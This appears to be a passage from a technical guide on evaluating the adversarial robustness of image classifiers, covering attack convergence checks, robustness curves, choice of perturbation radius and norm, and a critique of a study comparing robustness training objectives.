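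The attack used for the main results is designed to raise the score of only one competing class, so an image can count as a survivor even if the network now assigns it to a third class. A check that allowed every class gave almost the same correlation, +0.797. The main results are also limited to a very small radius. An L2 change of 0.25, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, moves each value by about a sixth of one brightness level out of 255.

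The third limit is that the 42 encoders were not trained for robustness. Huang and colleagues tested four robust encoders separately, and none lost any survivors between ten and 200 steps, mainly because their slack was much larger at this radius. They might well lose some at a large enough radius.

### When extra steps stop mattering

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested networks that use brain signals (EEG) to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. In a pilot test with an L∞ radius of 0.005, accuracy was 37.36% after 10, 20 and 50 PGD steps. They therefore used 20 steps, with five restarts, for the main experiments. Accuracy on the full test set was lower, at 22.83% for the uncompressed network, so the pilot shows only that accuracy had levelled off on the pilot data.

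One-step FGSM was almost as effective as PGD, leaving accuracy at most 0.93 points higher at each of the four radii tested. This suggests that the loss is nearly linear within such small balls and that a single gradient is enough to find most violations.

Rehman and Shafique also checked for gradient masking in a compressed version of the network. Its accuracy was 22.57% under direct attack and 22.78% on examples made on the uncompressed network. The transferred examples were no more effective than the direct attack, as expected without masking. But the two networks' gradients pointed in almost the same direction, so any masking they shared would have weakened both attacks. Examples from an unrelated network or a gradient-free attack would have been a better check.

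An attack's path can also show whether it needed more steps. Durgule recorded 20-step attacks on 3,000 correctly classified Fashion-MNIST images for each of three networks, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training at radii of 0.1 and 0.2. The ordinary network usually failed after the first step. The average loss on all three levelled off before step 20, which suggests that the search had mostly converged, although an average can hide individual images whose loss was still rising.

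The two adversarially trained networks ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, under attacks at a radius of 0.1. Their robust accuracies at that radius were also close, 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar loss curves. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, but compares them with robust accuracies at a radius of 0.2, which were 8.35% and 68.24%.

Durgule measured how closely successive gradients pointed in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means identical. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 was slightly more robust despite its less stable gradients, so unstable gradients alone don't show that a network is fragile or that an attack on it has failed.

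### A checklist for failed attacks

| Warning sign | What it implies | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| More steps or restarts keep lowering the score | The search hasn't converged, and the current score is too high | Increase both until the score levels off |
| A one-step attack beats PGD | PGD's steps are too short, or it gets stuck on the way | Longer steps, Auto-PGD |
| Gradient-free attacks or examples from another network beat PGD | The gradients don't lead to violations that exist | Another attack loss, or a fix for random or non-differentiable parts |
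| A huge radius leaves survivors | PGD can't find violations that must exist | Another attack loss, more restarts, a gradient-free attack |
| Many gradients are exactly zero | The loss is flat or saturated | A loss based on the logits |
| The score rises as the radius grows | The search worked less well in the larger ball | More search effort at the larger radius |

The comparisons between attacks work best image by image, because FGSM may break fewer images than PGD overall but still break some that PGD missed. Each of those images proves that PGD failed to find an adversarial example that exists. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found the last sign in the table when it ran Auto-PGD on one of its ballot-reading networks.

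The huge-radius test works for CR because the right answer is known in advance. With an L∞ radius of 0.5, an attack can turn any image uniform mid-grey. The network assigns that grey image to one class, so only images of that class can be robust, and these make up at most 10% of a test set with ten equal classes. With a radius of 1, an attack can turn any image into any other, so no image is robust unless the network always predicts the same class.

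SR has no such fixed answer, since a network whose outputs barely vary can satisfy it at any radius. But with a radius of 1, every other test image is an allowed perturbation. If the network's output on any of them is more than δ away from its output on the clean image, SR fails, and PGD should find a violation.

Breaking a defence at a huge radius doesn't prove that the attack works at a small one. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked several defences based on image compression with 400 PGD steps at a large radius. All but one failed, and the paper attributes the exception to gradient masking. It then goes too far by treating the other defences' accuracy at smaller radii as genuine robustness. Violations are easier to find in a large ball, and PGD may still miss the rarer ones in a small ball.

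Pintor and colleagues turned several warning signs into automatic tests. One flags an image if the best loss changed by at least 1% of its full range during the last ten steps, which suggests that the attack stopped too early. Another flags an attack that found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later point that wasn't adversarial. The PGD code in all four of the most widely used attack libraries could make this mistake. Pintor and colleagues warn that passing every test doesn't rule out a better attack.

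If the score is still falling as steps are added, the search is incomplete. A level score is necessary evidence of convergence but not sufficient, because a stuck attack also produces one. On the CIFAR-10 network with zero gradients, more cross-entropy steps would have left the score near 80%, even though another loss brought it down to 41%. A level score is much more convincing when attacks with different losses, and at least one that doesn't use gradients, fail to break any more images.

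## Setting the perturbation radius and reading robustness curves

To measure how robustness depends on the perturbation radius ε, a tester repeats the same attack at many values of ε. The number of steps and restarts stays fixed, and the step size stays proportional to ε so that the attack can cross a large ball in as few steps as a small one. The plotted results form a robustness curve, a term from *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019), which proposed such curves as a replacement for scores at a single radius.

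The curve shows the robust error R(ε), the share of inputs with a violation somewhere within ε:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\hat{x}\in X}\mathbb{I}\big[\exists x:\ \|x-\hat{x}\|\le\varepsilon \ \text{and}\ P(x)\ \text{fails}\big]$$

R(ε) is the fraction of inputs whose breaking distance, the distance to the nearest violation, is at most ε. It equals 1 minus constraint satisfaction. Many papers plot robust accuracy, 1 − R(ε), which is the same curve flipped vertically.

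### Why the true curve never recovers

A larger ball contains every smaller one, so the true robust error cannot fall as ε grows. This holds for CR, SCR, SR and LR as long as η, δ and L stay fixed.

If the tester changes the output limits along with the radius, robustness can show a real recovery at a larger radius. Suppose a network's output changes by 1 at a distance of 0.1 from the clean input, and never by more than 1 at any distance. With δ set to 5ε, the network violates SR at ε = 0.1, where the limit is 0.5, but satisfies it at ε = 0.3, where the limit is 1.5.

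With fixed parameters, a recovery means that the attack missed violations at the larger radius. For example, *Busting the Paper Ballot* used Auto-PGD, first with cross-entropy and then with the negative margin, to attack networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a ballot bubble. The table shows the accuracy left at each L∞ radius.

| Network and attack loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
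|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, negative margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, negative margin | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

A tester can remove such recoveries by reusing every counterexample at all larger radii. For ResNet-20, this would cap the cross-entropy curve at 16.8%, still far too high. A curve that never recovers can also be wrong. Another ResNet-20, trained only on clearly empty and clearly filled bubbles, kept 100% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack at every radius up to 255/255, where the attack may turn any image into any other. When the attack used the negative margin as its loss, accuracy fell to 50% at 64/255 and to zero at 255/255.

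*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) found the same warning sign in the published evaluation of the AI-Guardian defence. On MNIST, Auto-PGD succeeded on 20% of images at a radius of 0.75 but on fewer than 10% at 1.0. The original evaluation also reported success rates below 30% at a radius of 2.0, which is twice the distance from black to white. An attack designed for the defence got images misclassified as a chosen class 92% of the time at a radius of only 0.25.

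### Reading a curve from left to right

At ε = 0 the ball contains only the clean image, so a CR curve starts at the network's clean accuracy. An SCR curve starts at the share of images whose true-class score is above η. SR and LR curves both start at 100%, because the output hasn't changed, but an LR curve may drop immediately, as in the two-logit example, where LR with L = 2.5 failed at every positive radius.

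Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which counts perturbed predictions that differ from the clean prediction rather than from the label. This curve starts at zero error even for a network that often misclassifies clean inputs, so two papers can report different robustness curves for the same network.

The slope of a robustness curve at a given radius shows how many images have their nearest violation at about that distance. For about 65% of the test images, the attack on Durgule's network trained at a radius of 0.1 first succeeded at a radius between 0.1 and 0.2. Where the curve is flat, either few images have their nearest violation in that range or the attack has got stuck.

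The curve reaches zero accuracy at the breaking distance of the single hardest image, which makes the end point a poor summary. The radius at which accuracy falls to 50% is the median breaking distance and is much less sensitive to outliers. The area under the accuracy curve is the average breaking distance:

$$\int_0^\infty \big(1-R(\varepsilon)\big)\,d\varepsilon \;=\; \text{mean breaking distance}$$

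*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists two common definitions of robustness: the worst-case loss at a given radius and the average smallest perturbation that causes a mistake. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the worst-case loss is the height of the curve at that radius, and the average smallest perturbation is the area under the whole curve. Images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation count as zero in the average.

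### How a single radius can mislead

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, showed that the choice of radius can decide which training method looks best. They attacked small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had released. One had ordinary training and the other four had some form of robust training:

- **Adversarial training** uses images that an attack has altered.
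- **Provable robust loss** lowers an upper limit on the worst loss within the ball.
- **Margin training** pushes the decision boundaries away from the training images, and here also uses adversarial training.
- **Two-norm margin training** does this for L∞ and L1 distances at once.

The table gives the robust error under PGD at three L∞ radii, so lower is better.

| Training method | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
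|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Provable loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Margin | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Two-norm margin | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Of the four robust methods, adversarial training has the lowest error at 1/255 and the highest at 8/255. It is last by only 0.01, which is too little to mean much. The reversal against the provable loss is much more convincing, since adversarial training leads by 0.05 at the smallest radius and trails by 0.19 at the largest. These errors come from PGD with a software library's default settings, so they may all be too low. But to undo the result at 8/255, PGD would have to have missed violations on at least 19% of the images when attacking the provably trained network.

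Clean accuracy probably explains part of the reversal. At a tiny radius, the ranking under CR is almost the same as the ranking on clean images, and provable training often reduces clean accuracy a lot. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a provably trained CIFAR-10 network classified 66.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 87.3% for an adversarially trained one. The provably trained network can overtake only at a radius where its flatter curve has offset its lower clean accuracy. Dong and colleagues also found that the order of defences changed with the radius.

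Risse and colleagues explain the crossing with a toy example. Two classifiers separate the same points perfectly, one with a smooth boundary and the other with a squiggly boundary. Half of the points lie within ε of the smooth boundary, and the rest are more than 2ε away. Every point lies between ε and 2ε from the squiggly boundary. Increasing the radius from ε to 2ε therefore leaves the smooth classifier's robust error at 0.5 but raises the squiggly classifier's from 0 to 1.

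They also prove that such reversals can happen any number of times. For any two disjoint finite sets of radii, there are data and two classifiers, A and B, such that A is better at every radius in one set and B is better at every radius in the other. The construction puts all the inputs on a line and gives each classifier its own group of vulnerable inputs. A switches from class 0 to class 1 at −4, and B switches at 4. The class-0 inputs are all to the left of −4, close to A's boundary but far from B's. The class-1 inputs are all to the right of 4, close to B's boundary but far from A's. Both classifiers get every input right, and the distances from each group's inputs to the nearby boundary can be chosen freely.

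Suppose there are two inputs at −5.5, two at −7.5, one at 4.5 and two at 6.5:

| Radius | Inputs on which A can be fooled | Inputs on which B can be fooled | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 | A |
| 2 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 | B |
| 3 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 | A |
| 4 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | B |

The printed proof assigns the two curves to the wrong classifiers, but swapping the classifiers' names fixes it. Real curves are unlikely to cross this often, but the theorem means there is no general guarantee that the classifier that is more robust at a few tested radii is also more robust at the radii between them.

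### Bends near the training radius

Risse and colleagues plotted robustness curves for networks whose training combined margin training with adversarial training at one fixed radius. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks were both trained at 0.1, and both curves changed slope at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues suggest that this may be overfitting to the radius. Training at 0.1 gives no reward for moving a boundary further than 0.1 from an image, so many images may end up with a boundary just beyond that distance. A test at exactly 0.1 would then overstate the networks' robustness.

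Durgule's Fashion-MNIST networks fit this explanation. Testing at a radius of 0.1 hardly distinguished the network trained at 0.1 from the one trained at 0.2, but at a test radius of 0.2, the network trained at 0.1 scored 60 percentage points lower.

Whether a sharp drop in robustness just past the training radius is a fault depends on why the tester chose that radius. If an attacker can't exceed a radius of 0.1, a network that is robust up to 0.1 is as robust as it needs to be. But most radii are only rough approximations of "small", and in those cases the drop is a bad sign.

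Training at a larger radius usually moves the bend in the curve outwards and can lower the start of the curve, which is the accuracy on clean images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), networks trained at 8/255 were consistently slightly less accurate on clean images than those trained at 4/255, across several medical datasets.

### Changing the norm

For a linear classifier with score w·x + b, Göpfert and colleagues give the distance from an input to the boundary under each norm:

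$$d_\infty=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_1}\qquad d_2=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2}$$

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The numerator is the same in both formulas, so changing the norm multiplies every breaking distance by the same constant. The curve therefore stretches or shrinks horizontally but keeps its shape.

But the constant differs between classifiers, and this can change which one is more robust. Let classifier A have weights (1, 0) and B have weights (1, 1). On some input, A's score is 1 and B's is 1.6. Under L∞, A's breaking distance is 1 and B's is 0.8, so A is more robust. Under L2, A's is still 1, but B's is 1.6/√2, or about 1.13, so B is more robust. B does worse under L∞ because it relies on both input coordinates, and an L∞ attacker may change both by the full radius.

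When the decision boundary is curved, even the shape of the robustness curve can change with the norm. Göpfert and colleagues place points around a parabola, each at an L2 distance of 1 from it. The L2 curve jumps from no errors to errors on every point at a radius of 1, while the L∞ and L1 curves rise in steps.

The same thing happens with trained networks. In Risse and colleagues' tests, a CIFAR-10 network with margin training for L2 was more robust than the network trained for two norms when the L∞ radius was 2/255, but less robust when the L2 radius was 0.1. Both radii are typical for their norm.

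More recent networks show much larger effects. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, one adversarially trained under L∞ and one under L2:

| Training norm | Accuracy at L∞ radius 8/255 | Accuracy at L2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 57.4% | 65.3% |
| L2 | 44.0% | 77.1% |

Göpfert and colleagues point out that robustness under L∞ implies robustness under L2 at the same numerical radius, because the L∞ ball contains the L2 ball. This guarantees very little in practice, since robustness at an L∞ radius of 8/255 implies L2 robustness only up to a radius of 0.031, one-sixteenth of the usual 0.5. The corners of that L∞ ball are at an L2 distance of 1.74 from the CIFAR-10 image at its center, so neither of the two standard balls contains the other, and a tester has to measure robustness under both norms.

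### Why the same radius is not equally hard for SR and LR

SR limits the change in output to δ at every radius, so a larger radius gives the attacker more perturbations to choose from under the same limit. If K is the network's smallest Lipschitz constant, every input satisfies SR up to a radius of δ/K, so the SR curve stays at 100% until at least that radius and falls later.

LR allows the output to change by at most L times the distance from the clean input. Near almost every input, a ReLU network is exactly linear, so the ratio of output change to input change depends only on the direction. If that ratio exceeds L in some direction, the input fails at every radius, however small. Other inputs fail only when the radius is large enough to include a point where the ratio exceeds L. LR curves can therefore drop early and then stay flat for a long stretch, even when the SR curve for the same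 network barely falls at first.

Under SCR and CR, the drop in score or margin that an image can tolerate depends on its clean output. For SCR, it is the amount by which the clean score exceeds η, and for CR, it is the clean margin. Images that can tolerate only a small drop fail first as the radius grows.

With pixels between 0 and 1, Casadio and colleagues' settings of δ = 10 and L = 10 allow the following output changes at the edge of the ball:

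| Radius | SR limit | LR limit | SR limit divided by LR limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

If a network's LR curve is far below its SR curve at ε = 0.01, the hundredfold difference between the two limits may fully explain the gap. The limits match only at ε = δ/L. At smaller radii, LR implies SR, while at larger radii a network can satisfy either without the other. The vertical gap between the curves therefore doesn't measure how much harder one kind of robustness is for the network to achieve.

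Predictions may be stable even when the LR curve is low. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) trained MNIST networks with an enforced Lipschitz constant of 1,000 under L∞ and aimed for clean margins of 100 or 300. By the M/(2L) rule, an image with a margin of 300 keeps its class up to a radius of 0.15. The same network could still violate LR with L = 10 at every radius.

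If the Lipschitz constant L is known, the clean margins M also give a lower bound on the whole CR accuracy curve, because every image with M > 2Lε must be safe. Anil and colleagues plotted such a bound alongside PGD accuracy, but their printed condition, M > Lε/2, is too lenient. For example, a network with logits x and −x has L = 1 and a margin of 0.6 at x = 0.3. Under their condition it would count as safe up to a radius of 1.2, but changing x by 0.3 produces a tie.

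### Choosing a radius

According to Risse and colleagues, the L∞ radii usually tested in papers were 0.1 or 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They knew of no reasons for these choices. The denominator is 255 because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255.

The ordinary 8-bit image format also sets a minimum size for realistic attacks. Huang and colleagues used an L∞ radius of 0.375/255 for one of their tests because ordinary image encoders still withstood attacks on some images at that radius. This is a sensible way to compare fragile networks, since a test on which every network scores zero can't rank them. But saving the picture in 8-bit format would erase changes that small, because every value would round back to the original.

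The data limit how large ε can be under CR, because no classifier can satisfy CR at two images with different labels if they are within 2ε of each other. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest L∞ distance between differently labelled examples in several datasets. Half that distance is the radius at which the first conflict appears.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | First conflict at radius |
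|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 |
| Smartphone motion sensors | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 |

Risse and colleagues place the unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness at the full distance, about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. Under the 2ε rule, the trade-off starts at half that distance. A radius of 0.3 is therefore feasible for MNIST but far too large for traffic signs. Durgule's larger radius of 0.2 is slightly too large for at least one pair of Fashion-MNIST images, though a few such pairs would hardly affect the score. Most of these distances come from samples of 10,000 examples, so a full dataset may contain closer pairs.

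A radius below the first conflict can still be too large. At 0.4, an attacker can remove most of the contrast from an MNIST digit, and a person might be unable to read it. For many applications, the relevant limit is what a person would notice. Göpfert and colleagues note that no norm can match human perception exactly, because people notice the same change more easily in some images than in others.

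The evidence on whether people can see perturbations of 8/255 is mixed. *Busting the Paper Ballot* judged changes of up to 8/255 invisible in ballot bubbles on a screen. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people were poor at spotting small perturbations but much better at spotting large ones, and the paper concludes that 8/255 may be too easy to notice. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compared its 8/255 perturbations with ordinary image edits using LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference on which identical images score 0. The perturbations averaged 0.067, close to the 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and well above the 0.006 for resaving the image as a high-quality JPEG. Some of the perturbations were visible on close inspection.

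Larger radii quickly become hard to defend as "small". *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has average LPIPS values of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. *RAID* does not call even its smallest perturbations imperceptible.

The attacker's situation may matter more than visibility when setting the radius. Carlini and colleagues note that altered malware has to keep working but doesn't have to resemble the original, so a small radius would be the wrong limit. For printed ballots, the attacker needs a change faint enough to escape notice but strong enough to survive printing and scanning. Attacks on empty bubbles at 16/255 reduced VGG-16's accuracy to zero when the images stayed digital. After printing and scanning, with a step to remove noise, its accuracy was still 100% at 32/255 and 81.2% at 64/255. For this network, the digital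 curve greatly overstates the danger from a printed attack.

The application also determines which accuracy level to look for on the curve. *Busting the Paper Ballot* calculates that an attack with only a 10% success rate could shift the result of a local race by about 2.5 percentage points if many voters leave that race blank. An election official would therefore want the radius at which accuracy first drops below, say, 99%, and would have little use for the radius at which it reaches 50%.

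### A full curve or one benchmark figure

Risse and colleagues looked at 22 robustness papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported a single radius, five reported a few, and five covered a wide range. One reason for testing few radii was that a separate attack at every radius takes a lot of computation.

Dong and colleagues get a curve with less computation by using binary search to find the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds on each image. They attack at a middle radius, then try a smaller one if the attack succeeds and a larger one if it fails. Eight attacks narrow a range of 0 to 1 to an interval of width 1/256. This method can badly overestimate the radius if the attack is weaker at large radii, as it was on the ballot-reading ResNet-20, because after a failure at 0.5 the search tries only larger radii and misses any violation at 0.1.

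Minimum-norm attacks search directly for the smallest successful perturbation. Scionis and colleagues adapted Auto-PGD to do this by shrinking the radius after a success and enlarging it after a failure. They combined it with other minimum-norm attacks and measured computation by counting forward and backward passes through the network. Each of their three settings produces a whole robustness curve, using 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes on average for a single radius.

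Measuring the whole curve loses little accuracy at the standard radius. On 13 networks that Scionis and colleagues had not used to design their combination of attacks, the 12,000-pass version found on average 1.5 percentage points more failures than AutoAttack under L2 and 0.2 points fewer under L∞. All of the attacks in the combination use gradients, so it would be a poor choice for a network with masked gradients.

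A tester with less time can use the fact that true robust error never falls as the radius grows. If network A has a lower robust error at 8/255 than network B has at 4/255, A must be better at every radius between the two. In Risse and colleagues' table, the provable loss has an error of 0.73 at 8/255 and ordinary training has 0.99 at 4/255, so the provable loss is better throughout that range, as far as the PGD results are accurate. The comparison with adversarial training, which has an error of 0.68 at 4/255, is inconclusive for the radii in between, even though the provable loss is ahead at both 4/255 and 8/255.

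Leaderboards still use a single radius for each norm. RobustBench, a widely used ranking of robust image classifiers, usually runs AutoAttack at 8/255 under L∞ and 0.5 under L2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 under L∞ for ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues recalculated AutoAttack rankings at ten radii. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places, and under L∞ all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two.

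These shifts are less of a problem for the standard radius than they seem. Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of networks whose L∞ curves crossed beyond that radius, so most of the L∞ changes must occur at smaller radii, where clean accuracy matters more. Some of the shifts may also be noise, since each test used 1,000 images and several networks had nearly equal scores.

Individual papers from 2025 and 2026 vary more. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* uses 4/255 throughout and checks 8/255 in an appendix. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* tests four radii but reports its main results at 8/255. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) reports several radii, and its results show why a search should be retuned for each one. Its estimator gave a robustness score of 52.49 at 32/255 after training at 16/255, but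 59.79 after training at 4/255. These few papers can't replace a new count like the one from 2020, but reporting one main radius, sometimes with a few others, still seems to be the norm.

Scionis and colleagues propose ranking networks by the area under the accuracy curve. They express this area as a share of the area for a hypothetical network that matches the best tested network on every image. This changes some results a lot. The ImageNet network with the highest accuracy at 4/255, 54.1%, ranks fourth by area. Another network is almost nine points less accurate at 4/255 but nearly equal by area, 74.1 against 75.0.

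Using the area avoids choosing one radius, but it gives all radii equal weight, including those at which anyone would notice the change. It can also hide the fact that two curves cross. In the toy example, suppose the squiggly boundary is 1.5ε from every point, while the smooth one is 0.5ε from half of them and 2.5ε from the rest. Both areas are 1.5ε, but the classifiers fail at different radii. Scionis and colleagues themselves advise choosing between networks based on the part of the curve that matters for the application.

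An agreed radius still has a big advantage because nobody can pick it after seeing the results. With only a curve, the developers of almost any network could find a range of radii where theirs looks best. The most useful report would give the score at a radius fixed in advance, alongside the full curve. If there is time to test only two more radii, half and double the agreed one are good choices, because they would reveal many of the places where curves cross and most cases where a network was tuned to the agreed radius.

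## Comparing trained networks under different definitions

To compare training methods, a team can train one network for SR and another for LR, then attack both networks under both definitions. Casadio and colleagues made the first comparison of this kind and concluded that training for a logically stronger definition also gives better protection under weaker ones. They found large differences between the networks, but their stronger definition also came with a much tighter limit on the output, which may explain most of the advantage.

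### How the networks were trained

Casadio and colleagues used two image datasets. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The second dataset, a reduced set of German traffic signs, has ten classes, with 12,660 training images and 4,170 test images, all cropped to 48 by 48 pixels and converted to greyscale. Every network had a layer of 100 ReLU neurons followed by ten outputs clamped between −100 and 100, and was trained for 100 passes through the data.

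The networks differed only in their training:

- The baseline minimised cross-entropy on clean images.
- Data augmentation added two altered copies of each training image, both within 0.1 of the original and with the same label. One version used random noise and another used FGSM.
- Adversarial training minimised cross-entropy on images altered by PGD.
- Constraint training minimised cross-entropy on clean images plus 0.2 times a penalty for violating SR, SCR or LR at a point found by PGD. The penalties came from DL2.
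- A control used the same sum but with cross-entropy as the penalty.

The settings were ε = 0.1, δ = 10, η = 0.52 and L = 10, with distances in L∞. The table shows accuracy on clean test images.

| Training | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Augmentation with random noise | 88.6% | 92.8% |
| Augmentation with FGSM | 88.8% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 83.5% |
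| Cross-entropy penalty (control) | 87.6% | 92.4% |
| SR penalty | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| SCR penalty | 88.1% | 91.9% |
| LR penalty | 86.6% | 93.1% |

Casadio and colleagues write that adversarial training lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. That figure compares adversarial training with FGSM augmentation on traffic signs. Compared with the baseline, it lowered accuracy by 8.9 points on traffic signs and 3.1 points on Fashion-MNIST.

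### Which networks resisted which attacks

Adversarial training and LR training gave the most security under both SR and SCR attacks. In one SR graph, the LR-trained network kept 100% security. Under LR attacks, only the LR-trained Fashion-MNIST network kept any security. The traffic-sign networks all failed completely, so we can't use the LR attacks to rank them.

Casadio and colleagues found that the LR-trained network was more secure than the SR-trained one under both kinds of attack. They also found that SCR training didn't help against SR attacks, or vice versa. They explain that LR implies SR, so training for LR should help with SR, but neither SR nor SCR implies the other, so training for one shouldn't be expected to help with the other.

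The paper's own results don't fit this explanation very well. LR and SCR don't imply each other either, yet LR training helped against SCR attacks, under which the LR-trained network was one of the two most secure.

Adversarial training is also a poor example of training for SR, although Casadio and colleagues pair the two. They arrive at SR by starting from adversarial training and measuring the output distance with the training loss. If that loss is cross-entropy, the SR condition becomes

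$$-\log p_y \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p_y \ge e^{-\delta}$$

The right-hand side is a minimum probability for the true class, which is SCR with a threshold of e^(−δ). A threshold of 0.52 gives δ ≈ 0.65. Adversarial training therefore fits SCR at least as well as SR, so its good result under SCR attacks is unsurprising.

### The weight of the penalty

The control network shows how much a ranking can depend on a training setting unrelated to the definition of robustness. The control and adversarial training both use cross-entropy on images altered by PGD. Adversarial training computes its loss only on these images, whereas the control also uses clean images, giving them a weight of 1 and the altered images a weight of 0.2, or one-sixth of the total weight.

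Under SR attacks, adversarial training did slightly better than SR training, while the control generally did worse. The same cross-entropy loss therefore did better than the SR penalty at one weight and worse at another. Clean accuracy also differed, with adversarial training scoring 83.5% on traffic signs and the control 92.4%.

Weighting every penalty by 0.2 doesn't make the comparison fair, because the penalties have different sizes. If an output moves by 30, the SR penalty is 30 − 10 = 20, while cross-entropy on the same image might be 2. Multiplying both by 0.2 still leaves the SR penalty ten times as large. A fairer test would train networks with each method at several weights and compare those with similar clean accuracy.

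### Data augmentation and network size

Whether data augmentation gives better security than the baseline depends on the architecture. On the small networks, it gave worse security. When Casadio and colleagues repeated the comparison with an 18-layer convolutional network from Fischer and colleagues, augmentation beat the baseline but still trailed adversarial training and constraint training.

Casadio and colleagues point out that augmentation is known to need larger networks. These networks may also have learned little from random noise. When tested on random points in the ε-ball, they had 100% constraint accuracy for SR and more than 98% for SCR, so noisy copies were rarely difficult. This would explain why random augmentation didn't help, but not why it did harm.

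Another possible explanation is that the clamp's zero gradients made PGD fail more often on the baseline. If augmentation kept the scores away from the clamp's limits, it would have made the network easier for PGD to attack without making it less robust.

The augmentation results also provide little evidence about CR as a training goal. Casadio and colleagues used augmentation as a substitute for CR training because DL2 had no loss for picking the highest-scoring class. But they added the augmented images to the dataset, while the SCR penalty used PGD to search for violations during training. The SCR-trained network resisted SCR attacks better than the augmented one, but this may be due more to the search than to the definition.

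### What formal verification found

Casadio and colleagues also used Marabou, a program that tries to prove a property for every point in a region, to check 200 images. These are the shares of Fashion-MNIST images on which it proved each definition:

| Trained with | SR | CR | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| SCR penalty | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| SR penalty | 65.8% | 2.0% | 0% |
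| LR penalty | 100% | 34.0% | 0% |

On traffic signs, the LR-trained network satisfied SR on 97% of images.

Each of the 200 images counts for half a percentage point, so SCR training raised CR satisfaction from three images to four. A one-image difference is too small to confirm that training for a stronger definition helps with a weaker one, although Casadio and colleagues present it as a small confirmation. The LR-trained network did show a real difference, satisfying CR on 68 images.

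The 65.8% figure is odd because it would mean 131.6 images out of 200. It matches 131 out of 199, so one image may be missing from that count. This doesn't change the ranking.

The table also shows that SR with δ = 10 guarantees little about predictions. The SR-trained network satisfied SR on about two-thirds of the images but CR on only four. Keeping the outputs within 10 of their clean values guarantees that the predicted class stays the same only if the clean margin is above 20, so almost none of those images can have had both a correct prediction and a margin that large. Even the LR-trained network, which satisfied SR on every image, can have met both conditions on at most 34% of images, unless Marabou failed to prove some true cases of CR.

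These results can't be used to check the attack results, because the verified networks were smaller than the attacked ones.

### Stronger definition or tighter limit?

At the edge of the ball, the LR setting allowed the output to move by only 1, while the SR setting allowed 10. The SR test then used a limit of 10 for both networks, so the LR-trained network had trained under a much stricter limit than the test required.

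During training, the difference between the two definitions almost disappears. Write d for the distance the output has moved at the point PGD finds. The penalties are

$$\text{SR: } \max(0,\ d-10) \qquad\qquad \text{LR: } \max(0,\ d-10\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_\infty)$$

The L∞ distance between x and x̂ is the largest change to any pixel. PGD usually moves at least one of the 784 pixels by the full 0.1, so this distance is usually 0.1. The LR penalty is then max(0, d − 1), where d is how far the output moved, which is the same as the SR penalty with δ = 1. If the output moves by 8, the penalty is 7 in LR training but zero in SR training, which uses a larger δ.

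So the experiment comes close to comparing SR training at δ = 10 with SR training at δ = 1. It shows that training to a tight limit makes a looser one easier to meet, which is useful to know but doesn't require a stronger definition. Separating the two explanations would take four networks:

| Trained for | Output limit at the edge of the ball | Did Casadio and colleagues train it? |
|---|---|---|
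| SR, δ = 10 | 10 | Yes |
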